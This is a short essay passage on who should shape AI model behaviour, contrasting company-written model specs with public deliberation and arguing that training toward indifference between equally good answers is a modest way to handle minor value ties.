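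Publishing a rule does not give anyone else a say in it. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that more people can understand and help shape, but OpenAI still writes the document. A public vote or a panel of citizens would have a better claim to decide how a model should discuss abortion or immigration than a company's staff or contractors. But neither could review the countless smaller ties that training leaves, many of which no one will ever notice. For these, indifference is a more modest aim than choosing a tie-breaker, because a developer can train on varied pairs of equal answers without first deciding what every difference between them is worth.
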